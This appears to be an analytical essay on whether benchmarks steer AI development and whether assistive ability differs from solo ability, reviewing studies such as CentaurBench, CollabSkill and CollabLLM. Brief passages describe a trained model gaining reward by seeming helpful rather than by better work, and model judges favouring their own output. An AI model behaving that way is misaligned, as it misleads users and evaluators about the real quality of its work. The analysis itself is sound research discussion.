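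SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues presented in 2024, is the most obvious case of a benchmark that may have steered development. It gives an AI system a software project and a description of a real problem reported in it. The system edits the code, and the project's own tests determine whether the problem is fixed. SWE-bench is an autonomous metric, and coding agents have improved greatly since it appeared.

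*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) calls benchmarks "a primary driver of agent development" but doesn't test the claim. The timing doesn't settle whether it is true. GitHub had been selling Copilot, a program that suggests code as a programmer types, since 2022, so AI that writes code had paying customers before SWE-bench existed. But Copilot began as an assistant, and demand for help with coding doesn't by itself explain why developers went on to build agents that repair a project alone. Gwern's argument that human overseers slow things down would explain it without benchmarks.

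In the incentive model, expected scores are Mv, but outsiders see only the scores, so it is hard for them to tell why a capability improved. Coding agents could have improved because benchmarks or customers gave coding a large weight in v, or because the entry for coding in M is large, meaning that coding responds unusually well to training. A test that a computer can run in seconds makes a benchmark easy to grade, and it can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning millions of times. Ease of checking could therefore have led to both SWE-bench and the agents that do well on it.

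Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on what benchmark designers respond to. They collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and compared them with O*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations. A language model classified a sample of the tasks by type of work and skill. Two people checked 90 of the tasks and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. The researchers then compared the number of tasks for each type of work with how many Americans do that work and what they earn.

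Computer and mathematical work dominated the benchmarks but accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Other kinds of work are also done largely on computers and pay well, yet they hardly appeared:

| Type of work | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

The benchmarks were just as lopsided in the skills they required. Getting information and working with computers took up a disproportionate share, while the whole category of interacting with others was nearly absent. These are the skills an assistant needs most, and the agents whose records Wang and colleagues examined struggled with them.

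Management and law have far fewer benchmarks than we would expect if the labor market determined what researchers test. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers mostly choose convenient tasks, meaning ones that are easy to describe in words and easy to check. This is evidence against the view that benchmarks merely follow demand. It leaves open whether benchmarks influence what developers train, because developers who train on easily checked tasks would favor code in the same way even if nobody published a benchmark.

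The comparison also doesn't weight tasks by how much attention developers pay to them. After sampling, SWE-bench and WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, each contributed 300 tasks. If developers care much more about SWE-bench, these figures understate the imbalance.

A convincing test of steering would need to compare tasks that are in similar demand but differ in benchmark coverage. The original SWE-bench took all its problems from Python projects. If its release changed what developers trained, agents should have begun improving faster at repairing Python code than code in other popular languages, relative to earlier trends. This comparison would probably understate the effect, since much of what a model learns from repairing Python also helps with Java. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Haupt and colleagues make such a comparison. Haupt and colleagues rely instead on studies of schools,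 health care and police forces, where workers shifted effort toward whatever the authorities counted. Those studies make it likely that AI developers respond to benchmarks too, but developers could raise scores without improving their models, as a school can by altering answer sheets.

The importance of easy checking is discouraging for advocates of assistive metrics. It takes hours to check whether a model helped someone write a better report, and longer to check whether the person learned anything. Even a prestigious assistive benchmark might have a small diagonal entry in M, because developers couldn't run enough trials with real people to train on it. They would probably use language models to simulate the people, and the gains would then depend on how realistic the simulation was.

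### Better at the test or better at the work

Haupt and colleagues cite many ways developers can raise a score without improving the model's ability to solve new problems. Test questions can end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. Developers can also publish only their best results, or adjust the wording of prompts until the score goes up.

Suppose the example includes a fourth activity, "test practice", which raises the measured assistive score by 2 points per unit of effort and affects nothing else, and let s be 0.3 again. With all the weight on assistance, the developer does 1 unit of general training, 0.3 of assistance training and 2 of test practice. The measured assistive score is 5.09, compared with 1 before the reform, but real assistance has risen only to 1.09. Anyone who saw only the measured score would think that the metric had transformed the model.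 Testing the model on new questions of the same kind would reveal the part of the gain that came from memorized answers, and results in actual work would reveal the rest.

Gains on one test of paid work do not reliably carry over to another. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare three benchmarks that all aim to represent valuable digital work outside programming. These were the best results in February 2026, and newer models have probably passed them:

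| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average time for a person | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing in 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance design, video, audio and similar projects | 29 hours | 4% |

GDPval's figure is the share of tasks on which experts judged the AI's output equal to or better than a professional's. By a similar standard, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index matched the freelancer on only one project in 25. Some of that gap comes from packaging, because, as Brand and Burnham point out, popular design programs such as Photoshop don't run in one of the harnesses used for the Remote Labor Index, so the agents had to use weaker substitutes. The projects also take longer than GDPval's tasks and require 3D models and video, which AI systems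 handle less well than text.

All three benchmarks give the agent one fixed set of instructions and grade what it submits, whereas clients and managers usually explain what they want over several conversations. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI systems that progress on these tests to be useful "more as assistants for performing isolated tasks than drop-in replacements for entire jobs". If systems score highly, they expect people to delegate separate tasks and spend more of their own time planning and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do.

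If they are right, training for autonomous metrics has also been producing assistants, and the off-diagonal entry between the two is clearly positive. But they state this as an expectation, and by help they mean taking over part of the work. Their view may be weak evidence about training for other kinds of help, such as asking good questions.

### Is the path already fixed?

In the incentive model, people can choose the weights in v. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that this choice won't matter for long. They call the decision between building agents and tools "a false choice" because they expect agents that replace workers to be so much more useful that someone is bound to build them. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and it ends with a job advertisement.

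Barnett and colleagues infer that people discover technologies in an order determined by physics and economics, soon after each one becomes possible. They estimate, for instance, that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern method of smelting aluminum in 1886. Representatives of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact also developed similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies.

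These cases are good evidence that one inventor's refusal rarely stops an invention. They are weaker evidence about which inventions never appeared, because nobody keeps a list of possible inventions that no one built. They also concern whether a technology arrives at all, while metric reform concerns the mix of abilities in AI models and how soon each one improves. Either of two inventors could have introduced the telephone in 1876, but that doesn't show whether new metrics can change that mix or timing.

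Barnett and colleagues consider technologies that societies have restrained. They argue that nuclear power declined in the United States because coal, oil and gas could do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a real exception, but note that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and that it became feasible only about a generation ago.

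Their distinction suggests that restraint in AI should be easier if a worker with a good assistant can do nearly what an agent does at nearly the same cost. Barnett and colleagues think the gap between the two will be enormous. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is Gwern's point about bottlenecks again, and it is strongest for work where the result is easy to specify and check. Wang and colleagues also reject a strict division between automating and augmenting, but they think which one an agent does depends on the size of the task. An agent can write a sorting program by itself while only helping with an algorithms lecture that includes it.

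Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology, and the value of a delay depends on its length. Suppose the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four months, which is roughly the recent pace on METR's chart. If the new metric causes a single 16% drop in task length, the figure from the earlier example, the developer loses about one month. If it instead slows the growth rate by 16%, each doubling takes about 4.8 months, and after two years the agent can handle tasks only about half as long as it otherwise would. The incentive model covers a single round of decisions, so it can't show which case is more realistic. Barnett and colleagues would object to either delay because they expect full automation to bring medical cures and great wealth, but that objection has no bearing on whether steering works.

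Other writers object to the determinism. Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can speed up some technologies relative to others, which is all that metric reform requires. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the proposal for team evaluations, grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but complains that Mechanize's argument ignores the possibility that it will get better at acting together. There are few enough leading AI companies that an agreement among them is conceivable, but each would gain by selling agents while the others held back.

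### The economists' case for steering

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give the fullest economic argument that people could change where the market is heading. They define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable, and imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives step-by-step instructions that untrained people can follow, so the mechanics' training loses its value. The second discusses a fault with a trained mechanic, recommends tests, and generates practice cases. Airlines could use either tool to keep planes flying. The third extends mechanics' skills to aerospace work that almost nobody does yet, so it doesn't expose existing workers to new competition. Acemoglu and colleagues call only the third tool unequivocally pro-worker.

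Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will mostly augment workers in the short run because its abilities are limited. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly argue that AI is currently more valuable as a collaborator because it makes mistakes. An automated system has to be right almost every time, while a tool that an expert supervises can be useful despite many errors. This argument weakens as models become more reliable, but Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AI will be able to do everything people can anytime soon.

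Acemoglu and colleagues also challenge the assumption that firms adopt the most productive technology. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because their employer depends on what they know, and managers can profit by making them replaceable. Suppose a firm produces goods worth 100 and pays its workers 50, although they could earn only 35 in other jobs, so its profit is 50. Machines that cost 30 would produce only 90, but the profit would be 60, so the firm buys them. Society's net gain falls from 65 (100 minus the 35 the workers could produce elsewhere) to 60 (90 minus the 30 spent on machines). Acemoglu and colleagues cite research which found that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn such premiums.

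They blame developers' focus on automation on habit and belief. The leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation, so changing course would be expensive. The field also treats machines that surpass people at everything as its highest goal, which affects what researchers, companies and funders choose to work on. If they are right about the effect of this goal, benchmarks could matter beyond their direct share of the reward, because a field uses benchmarks to help decide what counts as success. But they admit that there are no authoritative estimates of how much effort goes into each kind of AI, and they rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment.

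Their case for steering is mostly about packaging. They write that pro-worker AI "is not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different vision for using existing and emerging ones. They compare Empowerment Companion, an assistant that guides cleaners through their work, with Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers, and guess that the two differ little in technology and a great deal in what their makers intend. In another of their examples, a Chinese delivery platform added a program that converts between speech and text so that couriers with hearing impairments could talk to customers. Those couriers had been getting worse reviews than others with similar experience, and the program closed the gap. Any assistive metric would show a large gain, even though the platform only had to add a familiar technology to its app.

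The policies they discuss include changing the tax code, enforcing antitrust law and investing in AI for health care and education. In the incentive model, these would change what the market pays for, which made up 80% of the developer's reward in the example. If metrics and policies together moved half of the total reward to assistance, the autonomous score would fall by 40%, from 5 to 3, with s at 2. With s at 0.3 it would fall by only about 4%, so even large shifts in the market have little effect when nearly all useful training is general.

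Anyone who wants to reward pro-worker AI must be able to recognize it. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Joshua Gans says that after reading the paper, he doesn't know what the term means and doubts that anyone does. Gans co-wrote the earlier argument that one technology can automate one person's work and augment another's.

Data from Haupt and colleagues give him some support. They asked two people to rank the work activities that each of 28 test questions drew on, once for an AI working alone and once for an AI working with a person. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two people reached 0.72 for the AI working alone and 0.59 for the AI working with a person. The researchers then had a language model rank the activities for the full set of questions, and used the rankings to score each question by how much workers want AI's help with those activities. When they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for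 the ranking instead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.50. A developer who trained for the questions that scored high with one model would have put part of that effort into questions that scored low with the other.

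## Is helping people a separate ability from working alone?

In the incentive model, metric reform holds back autonomous ability only if training a model to be helpful does little to improve what it can do alone. One way to look for this gap is to rank existing models by how well they work alone and again by how much they help people. If the rankings match, one ability may account for both. If they differ, helping requires something more, which could be a habit or a good interface as easily as an ability.

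### One dimension in most benchmark scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained the pattern. AI researchers now apply similar statistics to models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

One common method is principal component analysis. Researchers first rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a variance of 1, which gives twelve benchmarks a total variance of 12. They then find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, called the first component. It would account for all 12 if the scores were perfectly correlated, and for little more than 1 if they were unrelated and there were many models.

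*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied the method to a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers with the same software. Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools. The other eight include graduate-level science questions, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions. In July 2026, 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons, so some models appear more than once. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance (9.53 out of 12), and every pair of benchmarks correlated positively.

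Zhu set a rule in advance for deciding whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. An additional factor would count only if it explained more variance than the corresponding factor does in 95% of random data sets of the same size. The second factor had a variance of 0.91, well below the required 1.57, so only the general factor counted.

When Zhu removed the effect of release date and extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on one of them. But so did a test of factual knowledge and a set of hard coding tasks, and the three factors overlapped a good deal. The grouping is weak evidence that doing paid work is a distinct ability, though it is worth testing on new data.

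A second test had a different result. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better than the average with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. They also improved predictions of the non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more on average. So the scores contain some structure that a single number doesn't capture, but it isn't specific to economic work. The test is also lenient, because the eleven predictors can include a benchmark very similar to the hidden one. Two of the twelve, for instance, are versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have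 been a sharper test.

The general factor may mostly reflect how much a developer has invested. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, whose sizes are public, and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for size. According to Zhu, subtracting the scores predicted from model size lowered the average correlation between test scores from 0.64 to 0.48.

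Developers mostly keep the sizes of the leading models secret, so Zhu used release dates instead. Date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing its effect lowered the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample is too small to tell how large the true drop is. Krakauer (2026) made a similar correction for 19 models and five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and the first component's share of the total variance fell from 90% to 77%.

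These corrections still leave a strong general factor, which supports the critics of metric reform. Whatever makes newer and larger models better seems to improve them at nearly everything on these leaderboards. Developers may still differ, however. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, nicknamed the second component in its analysis of benchmark scores "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. A component that follows one company's models could reflect that company's training choices, though the nickname alone doesn't show which ones.

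### Tests without a person

None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks includes a real person. The closest are τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, in which the model serves a customer played by another language model. *CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that such simulated users are excessively cooperative, write in a uniform style and show no realistic frustration. A model could do well with them and still be tiresome for people to work with.

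τ²-Bench fits the general pattern less well than the other economic benchmarks. It stands alone when Zhu groups the benchmarks by similarity, and it has the weakest link to the factor that the economic benchmarks share. It is tempting to read this as a trace of a separate skill in dealing with people. But the estimate of that link is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 is roughly a perfect match. τ³-Banking also has a simulated customer, and its link is almost as weak, at 0.54, but it overlaps with a factor for hard physics and reasoning instead of standing alone.

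The tests that Kearns and Krakauer used don't involve people either. They are mainly reasoning puzzles, exam questions and programming problems that a model solves alone. Factor analysis can find a dimension only if some of the tests measure it. If a school tested its pupils only in algebra, geometry and calculus, it would find a strong general factor but wouldn't learn whether the best mathematicians could teach.

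So the general factor describes how models perform alone, and it is only indirect evidence about how well they assist people. It does make one version of the critics' argument more plausible, because helping someone with law, physics or programming requires some knowledge of the subject, and a model's knowledge of different subjects tends to improve together. It is still unclear how much of an assistive score depends on that knowledge and how much depends on other skills, such as noticing what the other person has misunderstood.

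### Why current correlations can mislead

Even if researchers added a good assistive benchmark and it correlated perfectly with the autonomous ones, the correlation would not show that training for one improves performance on the other.

In a hypothetical example, three developers have budgets of 10, 20 and 40. Each spends 80% of its budget on training for solo work and 20% on training for assistance. Every unit spent raises the corresponding score by 1 point and leaves the other unchanged, so the two abilities don't overlap at all. If a new metric then persuades all three to split their budgets evenly, the scores change as follows:

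| | Solo score before | Assistive score before | Solo score after | Assistive score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Medium developer | 16 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Large developer | 32 | 8 | 20 | 20 |

The correlation is perfect both before and after the change because the larger developers do more of everything, yet every solo score has fallen by 37.5%. A factor analysis would show one general ability in either case, so it would not reveal that the metric could have this effect.

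Like these three, real developers use similar methods and much the same public text, and most of them sell to customers who want both kinds of work. Shao and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude use that classed 57% of interactions as augmentation and 43% as automation. If every developer serves a similar mix of customers, models will tend to improve at both kinds of work together, whether or not the abilities are related. The leading developers may not yet have varied the mix enough to show what would happen if it changed.

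Krakauer offers some evidence that the mix has begun to vary. He divided 22 models into four periods and analyzed each period separately, using the same four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs.

| Period | Models | Average correlation between benchmarks | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
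| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In his interpretation, developers first improved their models uniformly by making them larger. From late 2024, some built models that reason at length before answering, and their lead over other models was larger on hard mathematics and science than on tests of recall. If so, the general factor depends partly on what developers choose to train, and different choices could weaken it further, which would support the case for metric reform.

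However, the fall from 92% to 64% is much too uncertain to support that conclusion. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, which Krakauer himself says are too few to confirm a second factor. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. The 64% is therefore compatible with either no general factor or a strong one obscured by chance. The benchmarks had also become easy for the leading models. When every model scores near the maximum, most of the remaining variation is noise, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

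When Krakauer pools the models from all periods, the first component's share of the variance stays above 90% on the same four benchmarks. This isn't decisive either, because pooling old, weak models with new, strong ones will produce a general factor almost regardless of how scores vary within each generation.

He also reports that subtracting the general factor from five benchmarks leaves scores that mostly correlate negatively, by −0.24 on average, and takes this as a sign of specialization beneath the general factor. But the subtraction itself produces most of that effect. When all the benchmarks contribute about equally to the first component, as they do here, removing it makes each model's five remaining scores add up to nearly zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that remain positively correlated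 may be more informative. These are school arithmetic with short programs, and competition mathematics with graduate-level science. If these pairings are real, they separate carrying out a procedure from difficult reasoning, and a model does both alone.

### Helping a weaker model

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) directly compared working alone with helping. It tested models on seven tasks based on real work, in two modes. In the automation mode, a model did the task itself. In the assistance mode, it wrote guidance for a weaker model, the same one each time, which then did the task. A panel of language models compared the results in pairs, using criteria written for each task and without being told where each result came from. The researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times.

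The models' rankings at doing the tasks and at helping with them correlated only modestly. On five of the seven tasks, the model that was best at doing the task was not the best at helping with it. Most guidance was not useful. On three tasks, the weaker model did better without guidance than with guidance from any model, and only one model's guidance was better than none on average across the tasks.

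Even if a single ability determined both scores, noisy measurements would make the rankings differ. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning how closely a repeat of each test would reproduce its results. If the two abilities were identical, but the solo score had a reliability of 0.9 and the assistive score 0.4, the observed correlation would be 0.6. If guidance rarely helps, the assistive scores may well lie close together, which gives chance more influence on their order. Ten repetitions reduce the noise from individual runs, but they don't show how the models would rank on seven other tasks.

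Losing on five of seven tasks may also be a better result than it sounds. If eight models were equally good at helping, each would come first on about one of the seven tasks, so a solo winner that came first at helping on two would be doing slightly better than average.

Still, noise is unlikely to explain why guidance from capable models often made a weaker one do worse. Something besides the stronger model's knowledge of how to do the task must affect the result. Strong models may leave out steps they wouldn't need spelled out, or write long instructions that the weaker model can't follow. If so, helping well requires judging what the weaker model can manage, which solo benchmarks don't reward.

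But the rankings could also reflect propensity. A strong model might do much better with one more line of instruction, such as "keep it short" or "assume the reader will follow every sentence literally". It might also write out the finished work for the weaker model to copy, unless the rules forbid that. The rankings show what models did with the prompts they received, which may not be the best they could do.

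The weaker model is also an imperfect substitute for a person. An experienced worker can ignore bad advice, and often knows things about the job that the adviser doesn't. People can also ask what an instruction means, but in this test the guidance goes only one way. These differences make it risky to conclude that AI guidance would harm human workers on the same three tasks. The test also leaves out much of what advocates of metric reform want to encourage, such as asking good questions.

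Wongchamcharoen and colleagues show that a model can be good at a task and bad at helping with it. The critics claim the reverse, that a model good at helping must be good at the task. Both can be true if, as Yudkowsky suggested, an adviser needs every ability an agent needs, plus the ability to explain. A model that ranks high as a helper but really does badly alone would count against the critics.

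### Workers paired with agents

Shao and colleagues tested agents with 93 American workers, recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork, who had an average of nearly ten years' experience in their occupations. Each worker received tasks from their own field, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document, and worked on each with a randomly assigned agent. The workers earned $20 for a completed task, and the three with the highest estimated skill received bonuses. They completed 386 sessions, using about four prompts per session.

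Some workers are much better than others at using AI, so an agent could score well because it happened to get good partners. To allow for this, Shao and colleagues adapted a rating system from multiplayer video games. It treats the score of each session as

y = s_A + s_H + ε

where s_A is the agent's skill, s_H is the person's, and ε is random noise. Suppose one worker scores 80 with agent A and 74 with agent B, and a second worker scores 70 with B and 66 with C. The comparison within each worker suggests that A is 6 points better than B, and B is 4 points better than C, although nobody used both A and C. With more sessions, the system combines many such comparisons. It then ranks each agent by its estimated skill minus three standard deviations, so that an agent with few sessions can't reach the top by luck.

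The formula assumes that an agent adds the same amount to everyone's score. That may be wrong, since AI can help beginners much more than experts, as it did in technical support. The formula would give a middling rating to an agent that is excellent for beginners and useless to experts.

The researchers also ran three of the agents alone on the 165 tasks that the workers had attempted:

| Agent | Model | Rating with people | Average score alone |
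|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 Codex | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| Manus | Manus 1.6 Lite | 71.2 | not tested |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 | 69.6 | 79.4 |

Of the three agents tested both with people and alone, Claude Code was rated highest with people, followed by Codex and then Gemini CLI. The order reversed when they worked alone, though Claude Code scored only slightly below Codex. The difference between an agent's rating with people and its score alone isn't meaningful, because the ratings estimate only the agent's share of a joint result. All the models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones have replaced most of them.

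Three agents can be ranked in only six orders, so a complete reversal would happen by chance one time in six. The solo scores also lie within 2.3 points of one another. These differences may have been too small to predict which agent would work best with people. If Shao and colleagues had included a much weaker model, the two rankings would probably both have placed it last.

#### How stable the ranking is

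The rating system calculates a probability above 99.9% that Claude Code is better than Codex at working with people, and likewise that Claude Cowork is better than Claude Code. The ranking is less certain in a second check, in which Shao and colleagues recalculated it for 10,000 random samples of their sessions, allowing repeats. Claude Cowork came first in 71.3% of the samples and Claude Code in 23.3%.

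The second check is more believable. The rating system gives each agent's skill a standard deviation of about 0.15 points after roughly 77 sessions, which would make sense if single sessions varied by little more than 1 point out of 100. Real sessions surely vary far more. If their standard deviation were 15 points, the difference between two agents' averages would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 3.5-point gap between Claude Code and Codex would then be suggestive, and the 2.0-point gap between the two Claude products could easily be chance.

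Shao and colleagues also removed one worker at a time, then one task at a time, and the top two agents never changed places. The result therefore didn't come from a single unusual worker or task, but these checks provide little evidence about what a different 93 workers would have done.

#### Judges that were also contestants

Two language-model agents, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, graded the work, and both were among the agents under test. Gemini CLI wrote the grading criteria for each task. Each agent then graded the submission separately, and the final score was the average of the two grades. On 135 submissions, these scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the official ones, which is good but leaves much room for error.

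Models tend to score their own output higher when they act as judges, and averaging two judges reduces this bias without removing it. Codex had no judge of its own, so its scores may have been too low relative to both rivals. But a constant bias can't explain why Claude Code was 3.5 points ahead of Codex with people and 0.9 points behind it alone, because the same judges graded both kinds of work and the bias would have affected both comparisons equally. A varying bias could still matter, since a judge might favor its own model's work more strongly when no person has edited it. That might have contributed to Gemini CLI's high solo score, though it clearly didn't give Claude Code a high one.

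#### How much of the rating is packaging

Claude Code and Claude Cowork use the same model and share an implementation, but Claude Code runs in a text terminal and Claude Cowork has a graphical interface for people who aren't programmers. The graphical interface added 2.0 points, compared with a gap of 3.5 points between Claude Code and Codex. If both estimates are right, a developer could get an improvement more than half as large as the gap between two leading agents by changing only the packaging. The interface's effect is unsurprising, since many of the workers were not programmers and had to install the agent on their own computers.

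Shao and colleagues attribute the 3.5-point gap mainly to the models, because Claude Code and Codex both run in a terminal and work similarly. But their harnesses come from different companies, and on JobBench, changing the harness for the same Claude model made a larger difference than 3.5 points. Packaging may therefore explain part of the gap too, and defaults such as how often an agent stops to ask a question may explain another part.

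The prompts also differed, since an AI researcher carefully wrote the system prompt for the solo agents, while the workers wrote their own prompts. An agent that copes well with vague or incomplete requests would rank higher with people even if it were no better at collaborating in other ways. That ability is useful in an assistant, but it would also help an agent that receives one vague request and then works alone for hours.

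The workers made a large difference. Shao and colleagues compared each team's result with that of the same agent working alone. Teams with workers in the top quarter for estimated skill beat the solo agent 74% of the time, compared with only 27% for the bottom quarter. This comparison is somewhat circular because the skill estimates come from the same sessions, about four per worker, so lucky workers would end up in the top quarter. Records of what people did provide better evidence: workers who showed more of a list of good habits in using AI tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.26, while the number of messages they sent made almost no difference. A developer could therefore raise an assistive score by teaching users, without changing the model or its harness.

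None of these results shows an agent that does well with people but poorly alone, which is the example that would trouble the critics most. Claude Code did well with people, but when working alone it also scored within 2.3 points of the best agent. The tasks may partly explain this. They come from benchmarks designed for agents that work alone, with complete instructions and all the necessary files, and the agents averaged 77 to 79 out of 100 without help. A worker had little to add and could often just pass the task on.

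CentaurEval is a coding benchmark whose tasks models can hardly ever finish alone. In one condition, people repaired only procedural failures and left the thinking to the model. According to a published summary of the results, the best model then passed only 2.89% of tasks, less than a tenth of the rate that Luo and colleagues report for free collaboration. On these tasks, the models therefore mostly needed the person's reasoning rather than procedural repairs. But the study compares ways of working, so it doesn't show whether the models that do best alone are also the best partners.

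A larger version of the CollabSkill experiment could answer that question. At 77 sessions per agent and $20 per session, testing all 96 configurations from Zhu's analysis would cost about $150,000 in pay. Halving the random error would take four times as many sessions and about $600,000. Researchers could then add the assistive scores to the twelve benchmarks and see whether they form a separate factor. The models would still have been developed under today's incentives, so the results could not replace an experiment that trains one version of a model for assistance and another for solo work, then compares what they can do.

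## Does training a model to assist change what it can do?

Most post-training rewards a model for one reply at a time, which favors an immediate answer over a clarifying question. If someone asks for an essay on climate change, a finished essay will probably earn a higher reward than a question about its intended readers, even when the question would have led to a better essay. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded each reply for how the rest of the conversation turned out. Such experiments can show more than rankings of finished models, because the researchers choose the reward and can compare the model before and after training.

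### Rewarding a whole conversation

The method needs tasks with a known goal, such as a coding problem with tests, and a second language model to play the user. This simulated user knows the goal. Its instructions tell it to start with vague requests, mention personal preferences and occasionally make mistakes. The assistant sees only its messages. At each turn, training goes through these steps:

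1. The assistant drafts several replies to the user's latest message.
2. A program simulates three ways the conversation could continue after each reply, looking up to two turns ahead.
3. The program extracts the solution from each continuation and scores the conversation.
4. The average of the three scores becomes the reward for that reply.
5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

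A conversation's score is the quality of the solution, minus a penalty for length, plus a rating from 0 to 1 in which another language model judges how engaging the assistant was. For coding, the penalty is 0.0005 points per token, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a user wants a program that splits a text file into words, and the assistant can either write it at once or ask how to treat punctuation. With invented numbers, the rewards might be:

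| | Write the program at once | Ask about punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the solution | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Penalty for length | −0.80 (1,600 tokens) | −0.60 (1,200 tokens) |
| Judge's rating | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Reward | −0.07 | 0.87 |

Asking scores 0.94 points higher, but only 0.34 of that comes from better code. The other 0.60 comes from a shorter conversation and the judge's opinion of the assistant's manner, so a model can get much of its reward by seeming helpful.

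### What CollabLLM gained

Wu and colleagues trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using 500 conversations for each of three tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the assistant. They compared these versions with the original model, both with and without a long instruction to ask questions and make suggestions. The results below are for the version that did best on most measures, and all come from conversations with simulated users.

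| | Original model | Original with instruction | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to a target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Pass rate on coding problems | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Hard math problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity on the document task, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's headline figure, an 18.5% improvement in task performance, is an average of relative gains over the instructed model. In math, the gain is eight more problems solved out of 200, which could easily be due to chance.

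The instruction alone produced between a quarter and three-fifths of the improvement in task scores. That part was a change in propensity, since the weights stayed the same. Much of the rest may also have been a change in propensity, because Wu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights on a few hundred conversations per task, which is light fine-tuning by most standards. If a model's capability includes whatever light fine-tuning can bring out, the original Llama was already capable of most of what CollabLLM does. GPT-4o's role complicates this, because a small model can learn things from a stronger model's conversations that it would not have found by itself.

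Wu and colleagues report no scores on ordinary benchmarks that a model completes alone, so their results don't show whether autonomous performance rose, fell or stayed the same. The coding and math scores don't show this either, because a simulated user who knew the goal took part in every test.

A test on short stories comes closer to showing a change in ability. Some of its questions are ambiguous, such as where "they" went after a family outing when the child and the grandparents went different ways. After training on the coding task alone, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If it had only become more willing to ask, without getting better at spotting ambiguity, it would have asked about roughly 40% of the clear questions, according to the standard statistical model of such judgments. So CollabLLM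 probably got somewhat better at knowing when to ask.

In a test harness where nobody answers questions, an agent that stops to ask about clear instructions will fail tasks it could have done. Its score on autonomous tasks could fall a long way, then recover once someone told it not to ask.

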